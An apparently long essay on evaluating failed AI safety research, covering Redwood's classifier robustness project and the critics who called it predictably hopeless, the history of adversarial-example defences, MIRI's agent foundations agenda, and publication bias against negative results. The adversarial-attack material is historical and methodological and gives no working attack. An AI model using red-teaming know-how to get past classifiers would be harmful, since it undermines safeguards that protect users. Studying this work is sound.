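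Some later critics went further and called the failure wholly unsurprising, because hundreds or thousands of researchers had failed at similar defences for almost a decade. Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley professor who had advised Redwood, replied that one can tell an equally convincing story about any ambitious project after it fails. He thought the problem was well chosen and blamed the execution. The critics then said they did not object to the choice of problem, but they still thought a closer reading of earlier work would have shown how hard it was to defend against an attacker without limits.

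Their disagreement is largely about which earlier work was relevant. Nate Thomas, Redwood's chief executive, accepted a commenter's suggestion that the right comparison was with projects that hire people to find a language model's mistakes and then train on them. He could name only two main examples at the time, both datasets or benchmarks, and he recalled that a model from one of them had seemed much less robust than Redwood's. Two examples are too few to estimate the odds from. Work on images had a much longer and much worse record, but it involved a different task and a far more limited attacker.

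Steinhardt's own account doesn't fully support Redwood either. He said a random machine learning researcher would have called the project infeasible, though he wouldn't have dropped it for that reason. He also said the team spent several more months on simpler versions before giving up, when one or two should have been enough, and lost a few weeks to a difficulty already covered in the literature. A reviewer could criticise both without knowing how the project turned out.

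### Choosing the setting and staying with it

In 2014 researchers had just found that an excellent classifier could fail on a picture that looked unchanged, and nobody knew why. It was sensible to start with small, bounded changes, which made for a narrow version of the problem with clear rules and automatic scoring. No evidence at the time showed that solutions would fail to generalise, and research on this version produced a training method that improved scores and survived attempts to break it. If people had consistently described it as a toy problem, there would be little to criticise.

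By the middle of 2018, however, researchers knew that 18 defences had failed, that protection under one rule seemed not to extend to others, and that people with strong reasons to defend the setting could find no attacker who needed to follow its rules. Anyone who kept publishing defences as contributions to security should have answered Gilmer and colleagues, whereas those who continued for scientific reasons already had an answer. The same experiment could therefore be misdirected or reasonable, depending on whether it was presented as a contribution to security or to science.

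The amount of effort is harder to excuse than its direction. Gilmer and colleagues noted that larger changes that leave the content intact were still mostly unexplored, while dozens of teams worked under one narrow rule that allowed only small changes. Philip Kitcher's argument for dividing a community between methods applies here, because nearly all the popular approaches relied on the same assumption. Gilmer and colleagues also suggested that this happened because a metric anyone can compute makes follow-up papers easy to write and draws people to a problem whether or not more of them are needed.

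The field responded thoroughly to the discovery that its robustness scores were inflated, but it was much slower to act on the argument that the scores measured the wrong thing. When researchers did start studying realistic attackers, it was probably more because of the arrival of chatbots than because of anything written in 2018.

Redwood's project fares differently on the same questions. Its attacker could write anything, so the 2018 objection didn't apply, and its worry about rare catastrophic failures was plausible. The paper had only twelve authors, so the project was small compared with the work on images. It was unlikely to succeed, as most experts would have told the team, but a small group can reasonably try something unlikely to work when success would be very valuable. The team ran the project less well than it could have and at first claimed too much for the result. Within months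 it published evidence against its own headline figure, although it already had a paper at a leading conference and could have kept quiet.

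## Agent foundations: what failed at MIRI, and how can outsiders tell?

Redwood published its error counts and its mistakes, so outsiders could argue in detail about why its classifier fell short. MIRI has given outsiders much less evidence. In December 2020 it announced that a research programme it had begun in 2017 had "largely failed", but it had published almost none of the programme's technical content. That programme was separate from agent foundations, though people sometimes read the announcement as MIRI's verdict on both. MIRI continued to work on agent foundations until the middle of 2024.

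### The 2014 agenda

MIRI switched to full-time technical research in 2013 and published its first research agenda the following year. In the introduction, excerpted in the forum post *MIRI posts its technical research agenda*, MIRI argued that researchers could already do theoretical work that would make it easier to design safe systems that are smarter than people.

Most of the agenda was about designing a highly reliable agent. The problems included how an ideal reasoner should judge the probability of a mathematical claim it hasn't had time to check, how it should make a choice that somebody else has already predicted, and how it can trust a more intelligent successor whose reasoning it can't follow in detail. Other problems concerned how to build systems that let people correct them, and systems that learn what people value.

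In *2018 Update*, Soares (2018), then MIRI's executive director, described the aim of its research as "deconfusion", which means getting to the point where people can think about a topic without accidentally talking nonsense. MIRI didn't expect anyone to build an AI directly from its agent foundations results. Soares used infinity as an example of confusion. At ten, he couldn't make sense of how eight plus infinity could still be infinity, and neither could the best mathematicians of 1700. By twenty he could, because later mathematicians had worked out the concepts and passed them on. He thought even careful researchers were still confused in this way about what it means to aim a powerful AI system at a goal.

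### Logical induction: a market in mathematical claims

The agenda's best-known result concerns uncertainty about mathematics. Under the usual rules of probability, anyone who accepts the axioms of arithmetic must give a probability of 1 to everything that follows from them, however long the proof. But a person who has no time to compute a distant digit of π will sensibly say there is a 10% chance that it's a 5. MIRI wanted a theory of why that is a good answer.

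Soares (2016) explained in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent MIRI Papers* that two MIRI papers each gave a method for half of the problem. One method kept probabilities consistent with logical relations, so two claims that can't both be true never had probabilities adding up to more than 1. The other picked up regularities, such as the fact that no digit seems to turn up in π more often than the rest. The simplest versions of the two methods were incompatible, but attempts to combine their advantages led to logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant and four colleagues published in September 2016.

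Logical induction treats each mathematical claim as a share that pays $1 if the claim is true and nothing if it's false. The share's price each day is the claim's probability that day. A program keeps searching for proofs while simulated traders buy and sell at the current prices.

Suppose two claims can't both be true but trade at 60 cents each. A trader who sells one share of each collects $1.20 and never pays out more than $1. Or suppose shares in "this digit of π is a 5" stay at 15 cents for later and later digits. A trader who sells one share on each of 1,000 digits collects $150 and pays out about $100. By starting with small stakes and reinvesting the winnings, the trader could go on like this forever without risking more than a fixed sum.

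A market is a logical inductor if no trader with an efficiently computable strategy can do this. Write V(n, w) for what a trader's cash and shares are worth after n days if w is the truth, where w can be any possibility that the proofs found so far haven't ruled out. The trader exploits the market if

V(n, w) has a lower bound, but no upper bound, over all n and w.

So the price of "this digit is a 5" has to settle at about 10 cents, unless the digits can be predicted efficiently, in which case the prices will come to reflect that. Garrabrant and his colleagues showed how to compute such prices. Their algorithm goes through a list of all the efficient traders, gives each a limited budget, and adds them one by one to a single combined trader. Each day it sets prices at which the combined trader can gain next to nothing, and a fixed-point theorem ensures that such prices exist.

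The guarantee applies only in the long run. A trader can profit from bad prices for a while, and the theorem puts no general limit on how long. The algorithm is also far too slow to use. Neither limitation troubled Soares, who wrote that machine learning researchers weren't using logical induction and weren't supposed to. He was excited because a few years earlier nobody at MIRI could have written down any theory of how to give sensible probabilities to mathematical facts, and now they could.

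Logical induction therefore succeeded by the standard MIRI had set itself. Before the result appeared, reviewers had already considered the separate question of whether it would make AI safer.

### Open Philanthropy's reviews of 2016

In 2016 Open Philanthropy examined MIRI's research before deciding how much money to give it. It asked for the best results of the previous 18 months, and MIRI sent five, four about probabilities for mathematical claims and one about systems that reason about themselves. Four technical advisers reviewed them, including Paul Christiano, who had worked with MIRI, and Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic. Open Philanthropy also commissioned outside reviews from seven computer science professors and a graduate student. Daniel Dewey, a programme officer there, spent about 100 hours trying to understand the agenda. Everyone except the outside reviewers then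 met for a day to compare impressions.

The reviewers generally found the work technically nontrivial but unimpressive, with one paper as a clear exception. Open Philanthropy summarized the advisers' view of the total output as roughly what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. The advisers mostly didn't think that solving the agenda's problems would be crucial for safety. They strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years.

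Open Philanthropy decided against giving MIRI $1.5 million a year for two years, enough to pay for four to six more researchers, and instead gave it $500,000. It explained that few people were qualified to assess the work, that MIRI had drawn attention to AI risk early, and that the field benefited from unusual approaches. Christiano, who had thought about these topics longer than the other advisers, also tended to be the most optimistic about MIRI's research.

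The review had a serious gap because no outside expert assessed logical induction, one of the five results. MIRI hadn't written it up and had asked Open Philanthropy to keep it confidential, so only Dewey and Christiano assessed it, from a presentation. The outside reviewers saw the two papers that led up to it, and Soares agreed with them that neither was compelling on its own.

Soares also accepted a good deal of other criticism. One reviewer wanted natural examples of claims for which the new method gave sensible probabilities and older ones didn't, and Soares agreed that the paper should have had some. The reviewer also complained that the algorithm worked through every possible proof and would take exponential time. Soares replied that the existing theories of ideal reasoning couldn't be computed at all, so he regarded a very slow algorithm as progress.

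Some objections were about whether the work was useful. An internal reviewer expected practical AI systems to reason by rules of thumb, so paradoxes about systems proving theorems about themselves would hardly matter. Soares answered that a rule of thumb probably won't work well if it approximates a method that doesn't work. Another reviewer noted that a system can miss a pattern and still be perfectly safe if it is suitably unsure of its predictions.

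Soares thought he and the advisers differed little about what was likely to happen by default. He agreed that people probably wouldn't have a principled understanding of how the first very capable AI systems reasoned. He disagreed with the advisers about how hard it would be to make such systems safe without that understanding, and about whether basic research could change which kind of AI came first.

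MIRI had predicted in writing that the reviewers probably wouldn't be impressed without much longer discussions than they had time for, whether or not MIRI had made progress. The prediction was right, but it can't count in MIRI's favour, because MIRI expected the same result either way.

The advisers' point about deep learning is better evidence of foresight, since they gave a reason and a condition years before MIRI dropped the work. But it doesn't show that the agenda was a bad bet in 2016. Karnofsky, who helped make the grant decision, then put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years at 10% or somewhat higher. On that estimate, the objection was strongest in a scenario that was unlikely. The advisers also had a more general doubt, that the problems weren't crucial on any timescale, but Open Philanthropy called its own view of the agenda's relevance particularly tentative.

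### The programme that began in 2017

In its *MIRI 2017 Fundraiser and Strategy Update* (2017), MIRI said it was starting new research directions while continuing with agent foundations. Soares described the new work in 2018 without giving technical details. The researchers were writing software, much of it in Haskell, to test their intuitions. They wanted an alternative to gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment of weights that trains today's neural networks, designed from the start so that people could understand and direct the resulting systems.

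| | Agent foundations | Directions begun in 2017 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Main activity | Mathematics of idealised reasoning and agency | Software experiments and new foundations for optimisation |
| Publication | Papers and essays; from 2018 only part of the work | Themes only, almost no technical content |
| Outcome | MIRI parted with the team in June 2024 | MIRI said in December 2020 that it had largely failed |
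| Reason given | Significant results unlikely to come in time | Progress too slow; underlying cause uncertain |

The two programmes are easy to confuse because people also use "agent foundations" for any attempt to understand agency from first principles, and the 2017 work fits that description. Soares saw the programmes as different approaches to the same problem, and he told readers that if logical induction didn't excite them, the new work probably wouldn't either.

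MIRI (2020) wrote in its strategy update for that year that it had made limited progress on the research directions it started in 2017, which had been its largest focus. It told its newsletter readers that it was scaling those directions back. MIRI had also run other research alongside them, and it named some of this as its most interesting public work of the year. Garrabrant had developed Cartesian frames, a way of describing agents that doesn't assume a fixed boundary between an agent and its surroundings. Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel had worked on infra-Bayesianism, a theory of how to reason when the truth may not be among the hypotheses one is considering. Both projects continue the 2014 agenda's line of questions.

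### Three possible causes

Soares wrote that he didn't know whether the 2017 project failed because MIRI carried it out badly, because the domain was inherently difficult, or because the underlying theory was flawed. Only a flaw in the theory would refute the idea behind the project. If poor execution was the cause, another team could succeed with the same idea. If the difficulty of the domain was the cause, the same team might have succeeded with more time.

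As with whole agendas, a project's failure is weaker evidence against its theory if the project was likely to fail anyway. Suppose that half of all theories like MIRI's are flawed, that projects based on flawed theories always fail, and that projects based on sound ones still fail 80% of the time because the work is hard and people make mistakes. A failure then raises the chance that the theory was flawed only from 50% to about 56%. If projects based on sound theories failed 20% of the time, the chance would rise to about 83%.

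MIRI's project was much closer to the first situation. MIRI was trying to replace the method that nearly all modern AI depends on, and Soares had said in 2018 that there were many foolish or doomed ways to attempt this.

Outsiders could narrow down the cause of the failure if they had the details. If the theory was flawed, the experiments should have failed repeatedly in similar ways, however well the researchers ran them. Poor execution should show up as abandoned code, staff in the wrong roles or tests nobody ran. Soares saw these details from the inside and still couldn't tell which it was, so the evidence may be ambiguous even to people who have it.

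He also used "failed" in a limited sense, to mean that he and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in the project to give it their main effort. Many people at MIRI, including Soares, still had some hope in the theory. Some staff kept trying to rescue the work, while others left or moved to different experiments.

The failure does count against some claims Soares made. In 2018 he wrote that MIRI could now efficiently turn the work of good engineers into research progress, and he invited engineers to apply. He also wrote that nobody working on the new directions expected them to die soon. Two years later MIRI was looking for other plans. Whatever the cause, he had been too confident about how well the work would scale up.

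### Stopping because of a deadline

Soares also gave a reason for stopping that had little to do with whether the theory was right. He thought people had to solve the safety problem before anyone built artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI roughly as capable as people at all kinds of tasks. If a line of work was moving too slowly to finish in time, he thought it was better to switch to something that had a chance.

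Suppose a project is sure to succeed in 25 years, but its leaders expect AGI in ten. They should probably stop, even though they know the theory is correct. If they are wrong about the ten years, stopping was a mistake, but that wouldn't reveal anything about the theory either. The decision to stop therefore doesn't prove that the research was worthless, because the leaders based it on when they expected AGI and not on doubts about the theory.

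MIRI's leaders applied the same reasoning to agent foundations in 2024. In a poll in autumn 2023, MIRI's researchers gave a median estimate of nine years until AGI. Early in 2024, MIRI said it now put policy and communications ahead of research and wanted governments to agree to halt progress towards AI smarter than people. In its June newsletter, MIRI (2024) announced that the agent foundations team, including Garrabrant, would leave at the end of the month to continue as independent researchers. MIRI called some of the team's work "stellar", but Soares and Yudkowsky, who had sponsored the team, had become increasingly pessimistic that such work would produce significant results in time. MIRI had considered giving the team a different focus, or keeping it as an independent group under MIRI's legal structure, and decided against both.

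A reader objected to this in the LessWrong discussion of *MIRI's June 2024 Newsletter* (2024). MIRI was now campaigning for a long pause in AI development, and the reader argued that if governments did stop AI for decades, slow theoretical research would be worth having under way. A MIRI employee replied that the organisation was open to projects that would be useful only after a pause, but that its leaders didn't have enough hope in agent foundations to keep supporting it. The employee still thought it was good that somebody did the research.

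That reply suggests the deadline was only part of the reason. If the leaders had believed the research would succeed given 30 quiet years, they could have kept a few people on it as a hedge, at little cost to an organisation with a budget of several million dollars. They seem to have doubted it would succeed even with that much time, but they have published much less about that doubt than about the deadline.

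The team didn't find a new organisation where they could work together. In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*, Demski (2024), one of the researchers who had to leave, wrote that people inside and outside MIRI had advised him to continue roughly the same work. His main programme was "tiling agents", the study of when an agent that can rewrite itself, or build a successor, will preserve its safe properties. He opened an account where readers could pay him monthly, since he hadn't yet secured a grant. Supporters set up an organisation, AFFINE, on behalf of several former MIRI researchers, but it attracted relatively little money. One person involved reported in the LessWrong discussion that individuals would most likely still apply for funding separately.

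MIRI planned to hire communications and technical governance staff in 2025, and later that year Yudkowsky and Soares published a book for the general public about the danger of AI. Agent foundations research now depends on independent researchers. No organisation reports on all of them, so it is hard to say how many there are in 2026 or what they have achieved.

### Critics in 2023 and 2024

By the time MIRI changed course, scepticism about its research was common among AI safety researchers. McLean (2024) interviewed 17 experts between March 2023 and February 2024 for *Big Picture AI Safety*, published by the research non-profit FAR AI. Nine worried that the field had relied too much on certain theoretical arguments about AI risk. Four made a similar complaint about the field's research, mostly its past research, and two of them cited MIRI's dependence on idealised models of agents. Adrià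 Garriga-Alonso thought that past theory-only projects hadn't worked very well and that current ones wouldn't either.

Evan Hubinger defended MIRI's approach. He said empirical work looked very good by then but had looked much less promising three or four years earlier, because there were no highly capable general-purpose models to experiment on. His argument is more relevant than most of the criticism because it concerns what researchers could have done at the time. It is a better defense of MIRI's work in 2014 than in 2020, when large language models already existed, and it doesn't explain why MIRI chose these particular theoretical problems over others.

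McLean's interviews are weak evidence about MIRI. He approached several people there, but none was available, which he considered a particular problem because many of his respondents criticised the organisation. The best defence came from Hubinger, who had worked at MIRI in 2020 but had since left. McLean also warned that his sample wasn't representative and that a person who didn't mention a view might still hold it. All the interviews took place after MIRI had announced the failure of its 2017 programme and after ChatGPT had made language models famous, so they can't show what the same people would have said in 2014.

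### Judging work that nobody published

In 2018 MIRI made most of its research "nondisclosed-by-default", so results stayed inside the organisation unless somebody made a case for releasing them. Soares gave several reasons. He thought half-finished ideas weren't much use to other people and took time to explain. He worried that an insight into how to direct AI systems might also help people build more powerful ones, as probability theory had helped people develop machine learning. He and his colleagues had also noticed that they could think more freely when everyone in the room had agreed to keep the conversation private.

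He acknowledged that the policy would make it harder for MIRI to recruit, reduce the outside feedback it received, and make it harder for donors to know whether its work deserved support. He expected these drawbacks to be substantial but thought the policy would speed up research overall.

Shortly after losing his job, Demski wrote that secret research lacks the feedback that public research gets. His impression was that this slowed the work significantly, contrary to some views at MIRI. One former employee's impression doesn't settle the matter, and the 2017 programme may have been slow for other reasons. But the slow progress that MIRI reported two years after Soares's prediction about speed doesn't support that prediction.

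Some critics treat the secrecy itself as evidence. Ajeya Cotra, whose forecasts were at the centre of the argument about Open Philanthropy, told McLean that secrecy is a sign that a group's results aren't very good, because nobody with a different perspective has criticised them and people with impressive results are tempted to share them. Her point about feedback is strong, and MIRI had conceded much of it in advance. Her point about temptation is weaker, because MIRI adopted its secrecy rule for most of its research before it knew which projects would succeed. Outsiders have more reason to be suspicious of a group that decides case by case to hide its disappointing results.

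Non-publication weakens MIRI's defence as much as its critics' case. In the comments on *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser* (2025), a reader asked which past projects had failed but were still justifiable on what MIRI knew at the time. An employee, giving a personal opinion, called the agent foundations team a "slam dunk" and said that a big research push in 2020 and 2021 had been "absolutely the right bet" although essentially nothing came of it. This push may have been the 2017 programme, though the dates don't quite match. The employee also said that people at MIRI seemed well calibrated when they estimated a project's chance of working. If MIRI published the estimates and the results, they would be excellent evidence of good judgement. Without them, an outsider has no more reason to believe this than to believe a critic who says the project was obviously doomed.

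MIRI has published some dated forecasts. In *2018 research plans and predictions* (2018), Garrabrant took over from Soares and predicted how much progress MIRI would make that year in each area of its alignment research. A reviewer can compare such forecasts with the papers and essays that followed, except where MIRI withheld the results.

MIRI may also have less reason now to withhold its 2017 work. Soares wrote in 2018 that the danger of helping others build more powerful AI mattered less if AGI was close, because MIRI's ideas would have little time to influence them. MIRI's leaders now think AGI may well be close, and they dropped the project as their main effort almost six years ago. They could still reasonably worry about ideas that might help somebody after a pause, and writing up old notes takes time. But even a short account of what the team built and where it got stuck would let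 outsiders start to distinguish between Soares's three causes.

### The four questions, asked of both programmes

Agent foundations began with a reasonable choice of problem. In 2014 nobody had a highly capable general model to test, and it was at least plausible that people would need to understand reasoning and goals in principle before they could control a machine more intelligent than themselves. The case weakened as deep learning advanced, because the theory explained little about systems that researchers train without understanding. Soares replied that such systems would be unsafe for exactly that reason, and he may be right. Even if he is, the theory has to change how somebody builds AI to be useful, and MIRI's main attempt to develop another way of building it failed.

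Nobody at MIRI published odds of the agenda as a whole succeeding, but its early size was appropriate for a long shot. MIRI spent $1.65 million in 2015, and Open Philanthropy's refusal of the larger grant limited its growth. The reviewers' doubts were a good reason not to hire six more people that year, but Open Philanthropy was right not to treat them as a reason to close the team.

The investment after 2017 is harder to assess. MIRI spent between $5.4 million and $7.7 million a year from 2019 to 2023, with the peak in 2020, according to its end-of-year update (MIRI 2024). These totals aren't broken down by programme, and the 2020 figure includes the cost of moving staff during the pandemic. Open Philanthropy said in 2016 that it was unlikely to keep renewing its support for more than two or three years without a stronger case for the research, but in 2020 it gave MIRI $4.38 million. It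 may have seen a stronger case by then, possibly including unpublished work, or had other reasons.

Outsiders can judge the aim of the 2017 programme but hardly its odds of success. A way of building AI that people could understand from the start would have been extremely valuable, which justifies a small team even if the chance of success was a few per cent. It justifies an organisation's largest effort only if somebody had good evidence that the approach was working. Soares said in 2018 that there was such evidence, in the way each line of research kept opening up others, but he admitted that the progress was then visible mostly through abstract arguments. According to Lakatos, Carnap's programme also looked this way to the people inside it, and he thought it had drifted into solving problems it had created itself. A good theory may look the same in its early years, and readers who haven't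 seen the work can't tell which of the two the 2017 programme was.

MIRI's response to bad news is easier to judge because it reported on that response as it went. In December 2019 it said it was making steady progress but was disappointed with the concrete results. A year later it told donors that the programme had largely failed, held no formal winter fundraiser because it had no settled plan to offer them, and let some staff go. That was under four years after the work began and two years after Soares had advertised for engineers. Outside supporters couldn't see the research, so MIRI could have kept going for much longer without their being able to object.

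## What does a negative result contribute?

Because MIRI withheld the technical details of its 2017 programme, other researchers could not learn from its failure or check what caused it. A negative result is a finding that a method or hypothesis did not do what people hoped, and others can make little use of it unless they know how good the test was. If nobody published an agenda's early failures, critics also cannot fairly blame people who joined later for not taking them into account.

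### How much should a failed test change anyone's mind?

Suppose 30% of new methods of some kind work, and a team tests one of them. The test passes a working method 80% of the time and a useless one 10% of the time. Out of 100 such methods, 30 work, and six of those fail the test. Of the 70 useless ones, 63 fail. A method that fails therefore has a 6 in 69 chance of working, or about 9%.

A weaker test, perhaps with too few examples, might detect a working method only 30% of the time. Then 21 working methods fail along with the same 63 useless ones, and a method that fails still has a 21 in 84 chance of working, or 25%. The general formula is

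P(works | failed) = p(1 − s) / [p(1 − s) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

where p is the chance that the method works before anyone tests it, s is the chance that the test detects a working method (statisticians call this its power), and f is the chance that it passes a useless one.

| Chance that the test detects a working method | Chance that the method works, if it fails | Chance that the method works, if it passes |
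| --- | --- | --- |
| 80% | 9% | 77% |
| 30% | 25% | 56% |
| 10% | 30% | 30% |

In the bottom row the test passes working and useless methods equally often, so the result carries no information either way.

The difference between 9% and 25% matters when a critic accuses researchers of ignoring negative results. A team may be right to continue after a weak test fails, so the critic has to show that the test would probably have succeeded if the method worked.

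### Checking that the method really failed

Programming mistakes can make a working method fail. Suppose there is a one in four chance that the team's code contains an error that makes any method fail. With the stronger test, the chance that a method that failed actually works then rises from 9% to about 16%. The chance that a method that passed actually works stays at 77%, because such an error never helps a method pass. This is one reason to accept the advice in *Rethinking Image Processing for the Age of AI* (2026) that a convincing negative result often needs stronger controls than a small improvement does. A team can reduce this doubt by publishing its code, or by first using the same code to reproduce a known success.

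Unequal tuning has a similar effect. *A Controlled, Internally Audited Negative Result* (2026) examined a deepfake detector with extra components that analyse the frequencies in an image. The detector seemed to do worse than it should when it was trained as its design specified. That deficit disappeared when the researchers changed the whole training recipe, so reporting it would have been a false negative. Once they had matched the recipes, they still found no detectable gain from the extra components.

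Strong baselines matter for negative results as well as positive ones, because a weak baseline often hides a negative that the researchers would otherwise have found. McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, reviewed work that uses machine learning to solve the equations of fluid flow faster than conventional programs do. Of 76 articles that claimed to beat conventional programs, 60 had used a weak baseline. Some had compared a fast, rough method with a conventional program set to much higher accuracy, which slows it down. McGreivy and Hakim repeated ten of the comparisons with stronger baselines, and the conventional method won seven. Herrmann and colleagues (2024), in *Why We Must Rethink Empirical Research in Machine Learning*, cite a similar finding about language models, in which an older type of network beat newer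 ones once researchers had set it up properly.

Researchers also need to say beforehand what they expect and how they will measure it. Otherwise they can usually find some measure on which the method did well, and the negative result never gets reported. McGreivy and Hakim found articles that gave running times for some equations but not others, and articles that used a strong baseline in the text but a weaker one in the abstract. *HARK Side of Deep Learning* (2019) connects the field's aversion to negative results with running experiments without first fixing a hypothesis. Kantamneni and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing difficult conditions in which they had a reason to expect SAE probes to outperform the baselines.

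Writing down the expected result before an experiment also protects against hindsight bias. *Embracing Negative Results in Machine Learning* (Karl, Kemeter et al., 2024) proposes that reviewers of a failed new method consider how surprising the failure is, since an obvious one is rarely worth a paper. That seems sensible, but reviewers who already know the result may underestimate how surprising it was, so a forecast made beforehand is better evidence of surprise.

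### What a published failure saves

Suppose six teams would each spend four researcher-months on the same idea, which doesn't work. If nobody publishes, the field spends 24 months on it. If the first team takes another month to write up its failure, and the other five believe it and never start, the total is five months. The write-up saves less when teams work at the same time. If only two of the others haven't started when it appears, it saves eight months of work and takes one month to write.

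Whether other teams should accept a negative result depends on how strong the test was. Suppose a working method would be worth 30 researcher-months to the field, and the next team's test would detect one 80% of the time. If the method has a 30% chance of working before anyone has tried it, an attempt is worth 0.30 × 0.80 × 30, or 7.2 researcher-months on average, and takes four. After a negative result from the stronger test in the table, an attempt is worth about two, so the next team should do something else. After a negative result from the weaker test, it is still worth six, so the next team should go ahead, and it can use the write-up to design a better experiment.

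It is hard to measure how much effort a published failure saves because nobody knows which attempts it prevented. Some evidence comes from AI systems that carry out research, where an experimenter can run the same project with and without a record of past failures. In *Negative Knowledge as Failure-aware Shared Memory for AutoResearch* (Wang, 2026), one AI agent turned each failed attempt into a short structured record, which a second agent had to accept or reject before proposing its next experiment. Agents with these records did better than those without, used less computation, and solved some new problems that all the comparison systems failed on. The scientific problems came from only two areas of mathematical physics, and human teams may not use such records as diligently.

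### How rarely researchers publish negatives

Publication bias is the tendency to publish results or not depending on what they show. Psychologists call the unpublished results the file drawer.

*"Positive" Results Increase Down the Hierarchy of the Sciences* (Fanelli, 2010) examined 2,434 papers from 20 disciplines that declared they had tested a hypothesis. The evidence fully or partly supported the hypothesis in 84% of them, ranging from 70.2% in space science to 91.5% in psychology and psychiatry. The odds of a positive result were about twice as high in computer science as in space science, though the sample was too small to rule out chance. *Negative results are disappearing from most disciplines and countries* (Fanelli, 2012) examined a larger sample of over 4,600 papers, in which the share of positive results rose from 70% in 1990 to 86% in 2007.

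The title of that second paper claims more than its data support. Negative results had become a smaller share of a growing literature, but their absolute number had not fallen, as *A surge of p-values between 0.041 and 0.049 in recent decades* points out. In psychology, the imbalance also dates from well before 1990. *Publication bias in the social sciences since 1959* cites an early survey in which more than 97% of roughly 300 psychology articles reported significant results.

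A high share of positive results could mean that researchers are hiding failures, or that they mostly test hypotheses they have good reason to believe. A better test for hidden failures compares ordinary papers with registered reports, which a journal agrees to publish before anyone knows the results. Lee (2026), in *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing*, cites a comparison in psychology in which 96% of 152 standard papers were positive but only 44% of 71 registered reports were. Some of this gap may arise because researchers choose the registered format for hypotheses they doubt, but their doubts would have to be strong to explain all of it.

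Karl and colleagues argue that machine learning has a particularly strong bias against negative results, because reviewers treat a better benchmark score as a stand-in for a paper's worth. They give reasons and examples but don't count the missing papers, and they acknowledge that reviewers rejected some of their own work for uncompetitive results. McGreivy and Hakim come closer to measuring the bias. In their sample of abstracts that mentioned experimental results, 220 of 232 gave only positive ones, 12 gave both positive and negative ones, and none gave only negative ones. They also compared the 76 articles that claimed a method faster than conventional programs with 60 on a popular technique that researchers know to be slower. In the first group, 80% mentioned relative speed in the abstract, compared with 8% in the second, where only seven articles mentioned it anywhere. This evidence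 comes from one part of the field, but it is hard to explain without selective reporting.

More recent work shows that the bias persists in medicine and biology. Curry, Mercado-Lara and colleagues (2025), in *Ending publication bias*, report that fewer than two in 100 articles on prognostic markers or on animal models of stroke had null findings. They also cite an analysis of 215 neuroscience journals in which 180 did not explicitly welcome null studies and only 14 seemed to accept them without extra conditions. *Research integrity and transparency in CAM journals* found positive results in 81% of articles in four leading complementary medicine journals, up from 49% in an earlier analysis. Curry and colleagues add that the problem varies by discipline, and that Fanelli himself has since warned against assuming it is everywhere.

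None of these studies counted AI safety papers, though the shortage of published failures with SAEs before 2025 fits the pattern.

### Where researchers can publish them

Journals dedicated to negative results have had mixed success. Karl and colleagues list some in ecology and pharmacy, but say that one for machine learning and language processing had seen little activity in recent years. A data-mining journal published a special issue on unexpected results in 2011, but no second one followed.

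The ICBINB initiative (short for *I Can't Believe It's Not Better*) began holding workshops on negative results at NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences. Its 2022 edition asked authors to state a hypothesis, disprove it by experiment and preferably find out why it was wrong. Its 2026 workshop, which ICLR hosted in April, invited negative results on building, aligning and deploying language models. The papers tend to be narrow. PMLR's proceedings of the 2025 edition include one on how well general forecasting models perform on cloud computing data. Another series, the Workshop on Insights from Negative Results in NLP, also accepts theoretical arguments for why a method shouldn't work and demonstrations that a popular measure is faulty. These workshops show that researchers will write up failures when asked, but not how many failures remain unpublished or whether readers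 change their plans.

The larger conferences have been slower to make room for negative results. For its 2026 conference, NeurIPS (2026) asked main-track authors to choose a contribution type, and one option was "Negative Results", with a high bar for significance and originality. That bar keeps out trivial failures, but it may also keep out sound tests of ordinary ideas, the tests other teams are most likely to repeat.

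In *Machine Learning Conferences Should Establish a "Refutations and Critiques" Track*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) argue that conferences should give corrections the same standing as the work they correct. They cite a well-known paper claiming that adversarial examples reflect useful patterns in the data. A published critique of it has received about 2% as many citations. In another case, a researcher found that a new training algorithm had beaten a badly tuned rival. He documented this only on Twitter, saying that the field wouldn't value a paper about it.

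AI safety researchers often publish on forums rather than in peer-reviewed venues. DeepMind's result on harmful requests and Redwood's second thoughts about its classifier both appeared on forums within months, and other specialists raised detailed objections to DeepMind's post. Schaeffer and colleagues would still worry about relying on forums, because nobody has to check a post before it appears and an author's popularity can decide an argument.

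### Are most negatives worth publishing?

Karl and colleagues consider the objection that a failure in one setting has little value, since the team may have tuned the method badly, picked the wrong problem or made a programming error. They reply that positive results have the same weaknesses. This reply is fair for tuning and problem choice, because a small gain can also depend on lucky settings or a favorable dataset. It is less convincing for errors that stop a method from working, since these can only produce false failures.

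Many unpublished results are probably weak. Curry and colleagues note that researchers may reasonably lose confidence in an idea before they have checked a failure as carefully as they would check a success. Lee separates failures caused by a flawed method, sound experiments that found nothing, and cases where nobody can tell which happened. He thinks sound null results are almost always informative, while a flawed study is worth reporting only if other people are likely to make the same mistake. He also warns that publishing many careless reports could be worse than the current lack of reports. Lee hasn't tested whether people can apply his categories consistently, but they match the arithmetic, in which a weak test changes the reader's beliefs only slightly.

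Publishing a negative result takes less time than it seems to. In the example with six teams, the write-up took a month, and 160 people spending an hour each reading it would add roughly another. Since each repeated attempt takes four months, publication breaks even if it has a 50% chance of stopping a single team. Peer review takes additional time, and reviewers have little to spare. According to Lee, submissions to ICLR grew from roughly 7,000 in 2024 to nearly 20,000 in 2026. But a negative result doesn't need a full paper. Karl and colleagues suggest that researchers describe failed attempts in an appendix, and that competition winners report what they tried before the winning solution.

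### When a prominent failure ends a line of work too soon

Even a good test rejects some methods that work. In the first example, six of the 69 methods that failed the stronger test did work, and the field would lose all six if everybody gave up after one failure. If a method also failed a second independent test of the same quality, the chance that it works would fall from 9% to about 2%, so an important idea deserves at least one more attempt by somebody else. A famous but weak test is more dangerous, because 21 of the 84 methods it rejects do work, and readers may remember the result but forget how weak the test was.

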